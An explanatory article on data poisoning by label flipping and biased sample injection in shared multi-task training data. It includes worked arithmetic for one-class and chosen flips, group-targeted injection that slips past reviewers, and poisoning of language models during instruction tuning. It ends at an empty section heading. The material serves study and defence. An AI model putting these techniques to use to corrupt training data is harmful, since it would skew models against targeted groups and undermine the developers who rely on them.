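# Label flipping and biased sample injection in training data shared by several tasks

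## Shared training data and who can corrupt it

To train most machine learning systems, a developer gathers a large number of example inputs, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those answers. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting these examples to change what the model learns. An attacker can simply replace right answers with wrong ones, which researchers call label flipping, or can add examples skewed in one direction, which is called biased sample injection. Both are harder to reason about when one model learns several tasks from the same data, because an answer recorded for one task helps set parts of the model that the other tasks use.

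### One model, three tasks

Suppose a company wants to know three things about each comment on its website: whether the writer is pleased (sentiment), whether the comment is abusive (toxicity) and what it is about (topic). Each of these questions is a task. The answer is called a label, and a comment together with its label is a training example. "The courier was an idiot but the lamp is lovely" might have the labels positive, toxic and product quality. In practice, few comments have all three labels, because different people gathered the comments for different purposes. One collection has sentiment labels, another has toxicity labels and a third has topic labels, and the company combines them into one pool.

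It could train a separate model on each collection. Multi-task training instead produces one model, or several linked models, from the data of all the tasks, so that they share what they learn. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, describe the most common design for neural networks, in which some layers serve every task and further layers serve one task each. In the company's model the common layers turn a comment into a list of numbers, the shared representation, and three small output parts read sentiment, toxicity and topic off that list. Training looks for the settings that make a weighted sum of errors as small as possible:

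total error = a × (sentiment error) + b × (toxicity error) + c × (topic error)

The weights a, b and c set how much each task counts. All three error terms depend on the shared layers, so each toxicity label affects the representation that the sentiment part also uses. Developers want this because examples of insults also teach the model something about displeasure. Rezaei and Liu note that people sometimes add an auxiliary task only to improve the one they care about. A wrong toxicity label can therefore also harm sentiment predictions, though measuring how much requires experiments.

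### Changing labels and adding examples

Label flipping changes the labels of selected training examples and leaves the inputs unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes this as label modification. For example, an attacker might change the labels on 300 of the company's comments from "toxic" to "not toxic". The attacker may select the 300 at random (random flips) or pick the ones that will do the most damage (chosen flips).

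Biased sample injection adds examples, correctly or incorrectly labelled, that skew how groups, topics or answers appear in the pool. Suppose someone adds 500 abusive comments that all mention one neighbourhood and are correctly labelled toxic. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to correct, yet the pool now links the neighbourhood's name to abuse far more strongly than the company's real traffic does. Researchers call poisoned examples with correct labels clean-label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines a correct label as one that a human labeller would judge correct.

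They also complain, correctly, that terms vary from paper to paper. In their list of attacker capabilities, Rezaei and Liu use "data poisoning" only for changes to existing examples and call additions "data injection". In the current edition (March 2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe label flipping as generating training examples with incorrect or altered labels. That description covers both new and existing examples, so an experiment called label flipping may have added examples or changed the labels of existing ones.

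Flipping labels and injecting samples require different access. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, two of which are relevant here: "training data control", the power to insert or modify examples, and "label limit", a restriction on the attacker's control over labels. Injecting examples requires only permission to submit them, but to flip existing labels an attacker must be able to edit the stored records or be one of the people who assign the labels. If the company labels all submissions itself, an outsider can choose only the texts and is limited to clean-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call this situation realistic and give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform and antivirus signatures or some other outside method then supply the label.

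Attackers also differ in what they know. Random flips require no knowledge of the model, which is why Vassilev and colleagues describe label flipping as a simple black-box strategy, one in which the attacker sees little or nothing of the system's insides. To choose flips well, the attacker has to predict what the model will become after training on them. This requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, and it may take full ("white-box") access to the model and its data. An attacker with partial knowledge can work out the poison on a stand-in model and hope that it also works on the real one. For biased injection, the attacker mostly needs to know how the target group or topic appears in the data. In a shared pool, attackers also differ in whether they know which tasks are trained together in the same model. Someone who uploads a toxicity dataset to a public site may not know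 that a sentiment classifier will learn from it too.

### Counting the poison

Studies usually report a poisoning rate. Fendley and colleagues define it as

poisoning rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples

If the company has 10,000 toxicity examples and an attacker flips the labels on 300 of them, the poisoning rate is 3%. If the attacker adds 300 examples instead, the set grows to 10,300 and the rate is 2.9%. Some researchers divide by the clean examples only, which gives 3%. The difference is trivial here but large at high rates. If an attacker adds 5,000 examples to 10,000 clean ones, the rate is 33% when divided by the full set and 50% when divided by the clean examples.

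With a shared pool, the poisoning rate also depends on whether it is measured against one task's data or the whole pool. If each of the three tasks has 10,000 examples, those 300 flipped labels are 3% of the toxicity data and 1% of the pool, so a rate that sounds negligible for the pool can be substantial for the task. When the examples are texts of very different lengths, the rate also depends on whether it counts examples or tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *PoisonForge* (2026) is a benchmark for poisoning in instruction tuning, the stage at which developers fine-tune a language model on many tasks written as instructions with answers. In a representative set-up, its attacker inserts ten poisoned pairs, which make up about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the training tokens (roughly 3,000 of 171,000).

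### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They do not sort them by the number of tasks a model serves, so anyone classifying attacks on multi-task training has to use categories from work on single tasks. For systems that classify or predict, the taxonomy lists three attacker goals: breaking the system's availability, violating its integrity, and extracting private information. Attackers who flip labels or inject biased samples mostly pursue the first two.

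An availability attack lowers a system's overall performance until it is not worth using. The company's toxicity labels might become so unreliable that the company switches the feature off. This is the oldest aim in the literature. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker put many words from legitimate email into spam messages that entered the training set. The messages were correctly labeled as spam, but the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam and gave legitimate mail a higher spam score.

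Other attackers want to harm one group or topic and leave the rest alone. The taxonomy classes these as integrity attacks. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs, while subpopulation poisoning affects all inputs that share certain features, such as comments that mention the neighbourhood. The boundaries are not firm. Goldblum and colleagues classify an attack that makes a model less fair across a population as untargeted, even though it disadvantages particular people. An attacker can also target one task in a model that performs many. The attacker in *PoisonForge* tries to plant chosen content in the outputs for one task while the model behaves normally on the others.

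The remaining aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Vassilev and colleagues also count this as an integrity violation, but it requires more of the attacker, who must be able to place the trigger in the finished model's inputs.

How much data an attacker must poison depends on the goal. According to Vassilev and colleagues, flipping labels to reduce overall performance may take a large percentage of the data. An attacker who controls the labelling can change the model's output on a few chosen inputs with only a few mislabelled examples. Targeting a subpopulation requires very little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the group. Groups that are scarce in the training data are therefore easier to harm.

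### How outsiders reach a shared pool

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish passive from active manipulation. An outsider can passively leave corrupted material on the web for a collecting program to pick up, or actively send it to whoever assembles the data, for instance through a chatbot or a spam filter. Zhao and colleagues add third-party data vendors as another possible source of corrupted data.

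The most obvious way to corrupt multi-task training data is through an open task collection. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) give the example of FLAN in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. FLAN is a language model whose training data combine numerous open-source datasets. Hugging Face alone hosted over 100,000 public datasets when Fendley and colleagues wrote their review, and in the *PoisonForge* scenario a practitioner downloads one of them without checking it. Whoever uploads such a dataset controls its texts and labels, but not the other datasets in the mixture.

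Crowd work gives narrower access. A worker the company pays to label comments sets the labels but does not choose the comments, so a dishonest one can flip labels but cannot inject samples. The reverse is true when the crowd supplies the data itself. Goldblum and colleagues mention crowd sensing, in which people contribute readings from their phones. These systems often include a step to identify truthful contributors, but researchers have devised two attacks that get around it.

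User feedback can give an attacker a way to change labels and to add samples. With a "this is not abusive" button on the company's website, any visitor could contest a comment's label, and could also add new text through the comment box next to it. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI used examples that people had submitted in its playground, a web page for trying out its models.

Vassilev and colleagues think poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, and they list only a few documented cases. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than a day. Another involved the malware service VirusTotal. In each case the operator kept updating the system on incoming data after release, so attackers could target a system they had already seen working.

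Google's Gmail filter is also on their list, and *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives a first-hand account of attacks on it. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw the filter off by marking huge quantities of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large malicious attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is label flipping through a feedback button, since the spammers change an email's label without changing the email. Bursztein calls the tactic model skewing because the spammers hoped to shift the boundary the filter had learned between good mail and bad.

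Bursztein describes attempts but gives no figure for their effect on the filter, so the case is good evidence that people try this against a working product, but not that they succeed. It also doesn't show whether damage passes between tasks, because the reports concerned only whether an email was spam. Vassilev and colleagues instead describe attackers sending millions of emails to poison the classifier, at about the time of Tay. That sounds more like injection than flipping and may be a separate episode. Bursztein's account is the better source for what happened in the winter of 2017.

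### The same data without an attacker

A "not spam" report from a spammer leaves the same record as one from a reader who likes the newsletter, so nobody can tell intent from the label. The same is true of the labels on the company's comments. A tired worker may click the wrong box, and another may miss the sarcasm in a review. Several workers who do not know a dialect may read its friendly insults as abuse, and their honest mistakes then fall mostly on one group of speakers, much as an attacker's false labels would. Honest collection can also skew a pool, if the only comments saved about a neighbourhood were the ones that drew complaints. In Bursztein's account, the Gmail reports stand out because of their volume and the groups behind them, which no single report shows.

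Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws and other non-adversarial failures from their taxonomy. This distinction makes sense for a security team, because an attacker, unlike a careless annotator, will adapt to a defence. But identical records have the same effect on training, no matter who wrote them or why. An experiment with random label flips is therefore evidence about sloppy annotation as much as about sabotage. Deliberately chosen flips show something closer to a worst case, which honest error would rarely reach.

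In 2019, Rezaei and Liu raised the open question of whether someone could corrupt one task's data in order to attack another, and wrote that nobody had yet studied the security of multi-task learning. Their example was a developer who wants to detect facial expressions but has too little data, and so adds face recognition as an auxiliary task because public datasets exist for it. An attacker with no access to the expression data could poison the public face data instead. This would be indirect poisoning, whereas direct poisoning corrupts the data for the task under attack. Rezaei and Liu had a backdoor in mind but ran no experiment, and they warned that crafting such images was not trivial. They also asked whether, in systems that learn new tasks one after another, adding a few examples correctly labelled for the new task could ruin the model's performance on the old ones.

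## What flipped labels do to a model

We need to know how wrong labels affect their own task before we can tell whether the damage spreads to other tasks. That effect depends at least as much on which labels are wrong as on how many.

### Random flips

Take one of the company's comments and let p be the chance that a careful reader would call it toxic. For most comments p is close to 0 or 1, but readers disagree about sarcasm, so some comments fall in between. Now suppose someone picks a share e of the toxicity labels by lot and flips them. The comment carries the label "toxic" if the reader called it toxic and the flips missed it, or if the reader called it harmless and a flip hit it:

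observed chance of "toxic" = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With 20% flips, a comment that 90% of readers find toxic has that label 74% of the time, and one that 10% find toxic has it 26% of the time. A comment on which readers split evenly stays at 50%. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

observed chance − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, and every comment stays on the same side of the line. The best decision rule, which is to call a comment toxic when that is more likely than not, therefore does not change. At e = ½ the labels contain no information, and beyond that point the best rule for the corrupted labels is the reverse of the true one. With more than two possible answers, the right one can remain the most common label at higher noise rates. If there are ten topics and the wrong labels are spread evenly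 over the other nine, the right topic remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong.

With random flips, the company needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to learn the same rule equally well. This is because the flips shrink the gap between the observed chance and one half by the factor (1 − 2e), and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. The company needs 2.8 times as many examples at 20% flips, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%, so 10,000 comments with 40% flips are about as useful as 400 clean ones. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

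This result applies only to the best possible rule, which a particular training method may not find. For example, *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof by Manwani and Sastry that the loss function of the support vector machine, a classic kind of classifier, is not robust even to uniform random flips.

The derivation also assumes that flips don't depend on the content of the comment, but human mistakes do. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared real annotators' errors on two standard image collections with artificial errors at the same rate. Networks memorised the human errors more easily and learned less well, which the study attributes to people mislabelling ambiguous or misleading pictures. Random flips therefore somewhat understate the harm that careless annotation does to a model.

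### Flipping only one class

Suppose instead that the attacker relabels 30% of the toxic comments as harmless and leaves the harmless ones alone. A comment whose true chance of being toxic is p is now labelled toxic with chance 0.7 × p. A model that learns these labels well still calls a comment toxic when its chance of being labelled toxic exceeds 0.5, so p must now exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, rather than 0.5.

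The model now misses all comments with a true chance between 0.50 and 0.71. These are the veiled threats and sarcastic put-downs that most readers would call toxic but a sizeable minority would not. The model still catches a comment full of slurs, where p is 0.95 and the observed chance is 0.67, so testing it only on blatant abuse will not reveal the problem. It makes no new mistakes on harmless comments and will raise fewer false alarms.

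If the attacker relabels a share r of the toxic comments, the new cut-off is 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − r)). This gives 0.56 for 10% and 0.83 for 40%, and at 50% the model no longer flags any comment as toxic. One-class flips therefore have no safe range, unlike random flips, which are safe below one half. More data doesn't help, because the model only learns the wrong cut-off more precisely. The model still ranks the comments in the same order, so a company that knew 30% of the toxic comments had been relabelled could undo the damage by lowering its own cut-off to 0.35, but the attacker won't disclose that share.

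The number of flips can be small. If 1,000 of the company's 10,000 toxicity examples are toxic, flipping 30% of them changes 300 labels, a poisoning rate of 3%. Random flips at that rate would not change the best rule and would increase the amount of data needed by about 13%.

Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models*, distinguish between label noise that is completely random, noise that depends on the class, and noise that depends on the input. They consider class-dependent noise easy for a person to detect because it repeatedly affects the same class. That seems optimistic here, because only 300 of the 9,300 comments marked harmless have false labels. A reviewer who read 100 of those comments would see about three mistakes, which looks like ordinary carelessness.

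### Chosen flips

Random flips partly cancel out. A harmless comment marked toxic shifts the model's decision boundary one way, and a toxic comment marked harmless shifts it back. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip can make every flip shift the boundary in the same direction.

Researchers worked this out mainly on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary and try to leave as wide a gap as possible on either side of it. An SVM gives each example a score f, whose sign is the predicted class and whose size reflects the distance from the boundary. If the label y is written as +1 or −1, the penalty for an example during training is

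hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y × f)

A positive example with a score of 3 has a hinge loss of 0. If an attacker flips its label, the loss rises to 4. Flipping a positive example near the boundary, with a score of 0.1, raises its loss only from 0.9 to 1.1. Moving the boundary to accommodate the distant example can therefore reduce the loss far more, so a wrong label there can do more damage.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM by flipping labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, explain that the 2011 attack favoured examples that the clean model classified reliably, and coordinated the flips in the two classes to rotate the boundary as far as possible. It then compared many candidate sets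 of flips and kept the one that caused the highest test error.

Finding the most damaging set of flips by brute force is infeasible, because there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200 and each would require training a new model. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested four shortcuts against three simple strategies: flipping labels at random, nearest the boundary, and farthest from it.

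On an artificial dataset of 200 training examples, 20 chosen flips (10%) raised the test error from 2.5% to 21.75%. Further experiments used 500 training examples from each of five real datasets, with 20% of the labels flipped. The chosen flips raised the error to almost 50% on most of these datasets, which is no better than random guessing between two classes. The three simple strategies hardly reached 30%.

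Flipping the examples farthest from the boundary worked rather well when the SVM had to draw a straight boundary, but poorly when it could draw a curved one. A plausible reason is that a curved boundary can bend around a few distant errors without changing elsewhere. But it can also bend in the wrong place if the flips are well chosen, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that a more flexible SVM may be less secure against flipped labels than a simple one.

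Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used a greedy algorithm. It finds the single label flip that most increases the error on separate validation data, keeps it and looks for the next, retraining the model each time. They tested it on linear classifiers that distinguished malignant from benign tumours, handwritten 1s from 7s, and spam from ordinary mail. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. They did not test random flips, so the evidence that chosen flips do more damage than random ones comes from the comparison by Xiao and colleagues.

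All these figures come from tiny training sets (Paudice and colleagues used 100 examples) and from attackers who know the data and the learning algorithm completely. Paudice and colleagues admit that such complete knowledge is unrealistic and present it as a worst case. Attackers may need to know less, since Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 attack that worked on linear classifiers without access to their details. *BadLabel* (2023) notes that earlier label-flipping attacks were limited to simple linear models and two classes, and introduces one for deep networks with many classes.

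Attackers can also cause more errors per flip by concentrating their flips on one group of similar examples. The attack by Tavallali and colleagues sorts the training data into clusters and flips just over half of the labels in the smallest ones. Since a model tends to give similar inputs the same answer, it will tend to misclassify the whole of each altered cluster. If 40 of the company's comments mention a particular neighbourhood and all are harmless, 21 flips make "toxic" the majority label, and a model that follows the majority will misclassify all 40. This is why Tavallali and colleagues say their attack may raise the error on the training set by up to twice the share of flipped labels.

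The same factor of two appears in learning theory. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, when an adversary corrupts a share e of the labels, the test error has a lower bound of 2e. This is the worst case, and an attack on a real model may achieve much less. The cluster attack's small effect on the overall score is more worrying for the company. Getting 40 comments in 10,000 wrong lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which nobody would notice without checking that neighbourhood separately.

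### The clean pattern first, the wrong labels later

An SVM with a straight boundary has to compromise between conflicting labels because it can't separate two nearly identical comments. A large neural network can separate them, and Zhang and others showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit pure noise perfectly, as *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) recounts. Given enough training, such a network can reproduce every wrong label in the pool, though it usually learns them late.

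During training, each example pushes the model's prediction towards its own label, with a force proportional to the gap between the two. Suppose the pool contains 100 very similar insults, 20 of them wrongly marked harmless, and the untrained model gives each a 0.5 chance of being toxic. The 80 correct labels push the prediction up with a total force of 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the 20 wrong ones push it down with a force of 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the prediction rises. The forces balance at 0.8, where 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8 both equal 16.

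A model that could not distinguish the mislabeled insults from the others would stop there, with its predicted probability still on the correct side of one half. But a large network can identify them, perhaps by a misspelling or a user's name. By this point each wrong label affects the training update four times as strongly as each correct one, and the network starts to learn the exceptions.

*On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) reports that in deep networks trained on various classification problems, the clean examples cancel the contribution of the noisy ones early in training, but their dominance fades later. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, found the same two stages in a simple linear model with many input features, so the effect is not limited to deep networks.

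*Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the labels randomly changed. The network fitted the clean data first, and for a while it predicted the true class of many mislabelled pictures. Within 50 passes through the data, it had memorised almost all the wrong labels.

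Language models can show the same sequence. *Reason to Rote* (2025) covers models trained on arithmetic with some false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and only later memorised the false sums. By the end, they had near-perfect accuracy both in reproducing the false training answers and in solving new problems correctly. Memorising a wrong label evidently does not have to ruin a model's performance elsewhere, but addition is a favourable case because one exact rule covers every new problem. *On the Dynamics & Transferability* notes that, in general, networks trained on corrupted labels tend to do worse on correctly labelled test data.

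Networks do not always learn clean labels first, either. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), which also used arithmetic, the networks memorised noisy labels faster than clean ones. They quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training data but got much better at new problems only later. The same thing happened with three different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's settings. Stopping training early to keep only the clean pattern can therefore fail.

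### Three language models with flipped answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) is the most detailed recent test on language models. The study fine-tuned three pretrained models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion), on three tasks. The models learned to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative from 10,000 training examples, to answer questions about a passage from another 10,000, and to translate from English into French from 20,000.

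They then corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. In the sentiment data, they swapped positive and negative labels. For questions, they replaced the right answer with one drawn at random from the training data, and for translation they substituted an unrelated French sentence. As controls, they left the answers unchanged and put errors into the inputs, either typing errors in about 10% of the words or grammatical errors such as "the food were" at a rate of about 15%. They tested every model on 1,000 clean examples. They scored sentiment by accuracy, questions by an overlap measure called F1, and translation by BLEU, which compares a translation with a reference. Higher is better on all three.

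| Task | Model | Clean | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | 40% typing | 40% grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
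| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

The sentiment results broadly fit the arithmetic of random flips. With 20% of labels flipped, all three models lose less than four points. At 40%, where the 10,000 reviews should be worth about 400 clean ones, Qwen2 falls from 94.4 to 57.7, not far above chance, and Llama-2 falls from 94.1 to 85.1. Qwen2 and Llama-2 barely get worse at translation. This may be because the false translations have nothing in common, so no single wrong answer can outweigh the right one, but the study did not test this.

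The study reports average damage of 21% from flipped labels, which matches the mean relative drop across the nine rows at 40% flips. GPT-2's translation row raises that mean considerably. The model could hardly translate to begin with, and its fall from 5.1 to 1.8 counts as a 64% loss. Without that row, the mean is about 16%.

Typing and grammatical errors in the inputs had little effect, lowering scores by no more than about two points in any row. The study says that typing errors mostly improved the scores, but they did so in only 12 of its 27 cases. The comparison with flipped labels is also uneven, because a flip makes the whole answer wrong, while the typing errors leave nine words in ten intact. Still, it is clear enough that misspelt reviews harmed fine-tuning far less than wrong labels did.

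The Llama-2 results are hard to trust. The model's sentiment accuracy was higher with 30% of labels flipped than with clean data, and on questions it did much worse at 30% than at 40%. Each figure in the table appears to come from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the sentiment experiment at 40% with three other random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data, accuracy was 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2. The first run showed no damage. The last scored far below 50 on a two-way question, which may mean that the model often failed to write either label, and Llama-2 scored 1.1 before any fine-tuning. The 85.1 in the table is one result from a very wide range, and the apparent gain at 30% could easily be luck.

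According to an appendix, the 75.5 for GPT-2 comes from influence-based flips, meaning that the researchers selected examples by their estimated effect on the model. Random flips at the same rate left GPT-2 at 82.3, about seven points higher, which is evidence that choosing the examples makes label flipping more harmful in a language model too. The description of the main experiment does not mention the selection, so it is unclear whether the Qwen2 and Llama-2 figures also reflect chosen flips. If they do, they overstate the harm random errors would do.

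When each layer of a model trained on flipped labels was compared with the same layer of one trained on clean data, the early layers were generally similar and the later ones diverged, except for Qwen2 on translation. The similarity measure equals 1 when two layers arrange the test examples in the same way. The later layers also let a simple classifier predict the answer most accurately. Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words in its input against each other, changed very little.

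These changes are much larger than ordinary variation between training runs. Two clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89 on the similarity measure, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 under noise. With 40% of sentiment labels flipped, similarity in the last layer of Qwen2 was 0.26 for reviews whose predicted label had changed and only 0.61 for those whose predicted label had not. A model can therefore give the same answer while representing the review quite differently. *On the Dynamics & Transferability* cites work by Ketha and Ramaswamy, who found that the middle layers of other networks with poor test accuracy still contained much of the information needed for correct answers.

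The study shows how differently sentiment, question and translation tasks react to flipped labels in their own data, but it doesn't show whether damage spreads from one task to another. The prompts and training settings differ by model and task, and the results are reported for each pair, so the researchers appear to have fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each task. That would have kept wrong sentiment labels from affecting translation. The study does mention "task-specific layers", but the term refers to the layers where information about the answer is strongest, so it isn't evidence that flipped labels spare the layers that several tasks would share.

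## What injected biased samples do to a model

Models learn from how often inputs and labels occur together, so anyone who can submit training examples can change what a model learns by changing those frequencies. A careful reader can in principle spot a flipped label because it contradicts its input, but an injected example need not contain any such contradiction.

### Three kinds of skew

If a is the poisoning rate, the training examples come from a mixture:

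training distribution = (1 − a) × P + a × Q

P is the distribution of input-label pairs in the clean source, and Q is the distribution of the injected examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the same model, in which each example is poisoned with a fixed probability and otherwise clean. The harm comes from the differences between P and Q, because if they were identical, the attacker would just be giving the company more data.

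Q may contain more of one class. Suppose someone adds 1,000 ordinary, correctly labelled toxic comments to the company's 10,000 toxicity examples, of which 1,000 are toxic. The dataset now has 2,000 toxic comments and 9,000 harmless ones, which doubles the odds of toxicity for every comment. For a comment that a third of readers would call toxic, the odds rise from 1 to 2 to even. The model's cut-off has in effect dropped from 50% to 33%, so it will flag more borderline comments. Ordinary data collection can have the opposite effect. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a study in which two instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few texts as abusive. The researchers linked this to training data that were mostly not abusive.

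Injected samples may also come disproportionately from one group. Suppose 200 training comments include a word that one group uses as a friendly greeting and everyone else uses as an insult. The group wrote 120 of them and other people wrote 80, so a model that can't tell the speakers apart learns that the word is usually harmless. If someone adds 50 genuine insults by other people, the data contains 120 friendly uses and 130 hostile ones, and the model starts to treat the group's greetings as abuse, even though neither side has changed how it uses the word.

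Finally, Q may tie a label to an unrelated feature, as the SpamBayes attack did by filling correctly labelled spam with words from ordinary mail. Injection can also hide a real link between a feature and a label. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) proves that if an attacker keeps adding examples in which a feature takes each of its values equally often whatever the label, the feature becomes independent of the label in the training data as the number of added examples approaches infinity. The result therefore doesn't show how many examples an attacker would need in practice.

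### A small overall rate can be a large local one

Suppose the company has 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, and 100 of them mention a particular ethnic group. Of those 100, 50 are positive. Someone then adds 50 genuine negative reviews that mention the group:

positive share for the group = 50 ÷ 150 = 33%

positive share overall = 5,000 ÷ 10,050 = 49.75%

The poisoning rate is 0.5% for the reviews as a whole but 33% for those that mention the group. If p is the share of clean examples that mention the group and q is the share of injected ones that do, then

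local rate = a × q ÷ ((1 − a) × p + a × q)

Here p is 1% and q is 100%. If half of the clean reviews mentioned the group, the same 50 additions would give a local rate of only 1%.

If the model treats a mention of the group as evidence in its own right, the mention now roughly halves the odds that a review is positive. A lukewarm review with a 60% chance of being positive based on its other words drops to about 43%, so the model calls it negative. A glowing review drops only from 95% to about 90%. As with one-class flips, the model makes mistakes on doubtful cases, but here only on those that mention the group.

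A model that interprets text accurately may not learn the false link at all, because the complaints in the added reviews already explain their negative labels. When a review's text makes its label clear, the added samples don't change the best prediction. Skewed samples with correct labels therefore do the most harm where the text is ambiguous or the model relies on shortcuts.

Because every label is correct, a reviewer could see the skew only by separately counting the labels on reviews that mention the group. The reviewer would first have to think of checking that group, out of all the groups someone might have targeted.

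### Poisoning one group at a time

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) measured how much an attacker can damage a model's performance on one group only by adding examples. The attacker sees neither the training data nor the finished model, but has similar data and knows the type of network. In the main experiments, the attacker sorted these data into 100 clusters according to how a neural network represented them, then injected examples from one cluster with a wrong label. Because the labels are wrong, this is not clean-label poisoning.

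The researchers measure the number of added examples relative to the group's size, so at a ratio of 1, about half of the group's examples are wrong. The table gives their ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2 as local poisoning rates. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy the five worst-hit groups lost on average, and how many points the model lost outside the attacked group. For the larger models, the researchers retrained every layer of a pretrained network.

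| Data | Model | Loss at 33% | Loss at 50% | Loss at 67% | Loss elsewhere, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Smaller | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| | Larger | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace (gender from faces) | Smaller | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| | Larger | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Smaller | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| | Larger | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
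| UCI Adult (income) | Smaller | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the larger model lost 62 points on these groups at a local rate of 50%. Each attack used about 180 examples, or 0.7% of the training set, and lowered performance elsewhere by only 1.3 points.

The models did not simply learn the majority label in each group. At a local rate of 33%, where correct labels were the majority, the larger CIFAR-10 model still lost 29 points, perhaps because the wrong labels formed a majority in some parts of a cluster. At 67%, where wrong labels were the majority, the smaller IMDB model lost only 6 points, and no group in any experiment fell to zero accuracy.

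These figures are for the worst-affected groups, so the typical group lost less. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) used stronger attacks on the Adult data and confirmed that some groups are much easier to poison than others.

The attack also worked on groups defined by recorded characteristics, though usually less well. With two false examples added for every real one, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7% in the Adult data. In UTKFace, accuracy for one age group of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%. The accuracy drop for the worst-hit UTKFace group was exactly 40 points at all three ratios, which suggests that the test set had only a few of these faces.

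Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some kinds of learner are inherently vulnerable. If a learner makes one decision per group and has n examples from k groups, some attack with at most n ÷ k added examples will change what it learns more often than not. With 10,000 examples and 100 groups, that is at most 100 added examples. The more varied the data, the fewer added examples an attack needs. The proof relies on a simplified model of learning that fits nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar examples. The evidence that neural networks behave this way is only suggestive.

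### Widening the gap between groups

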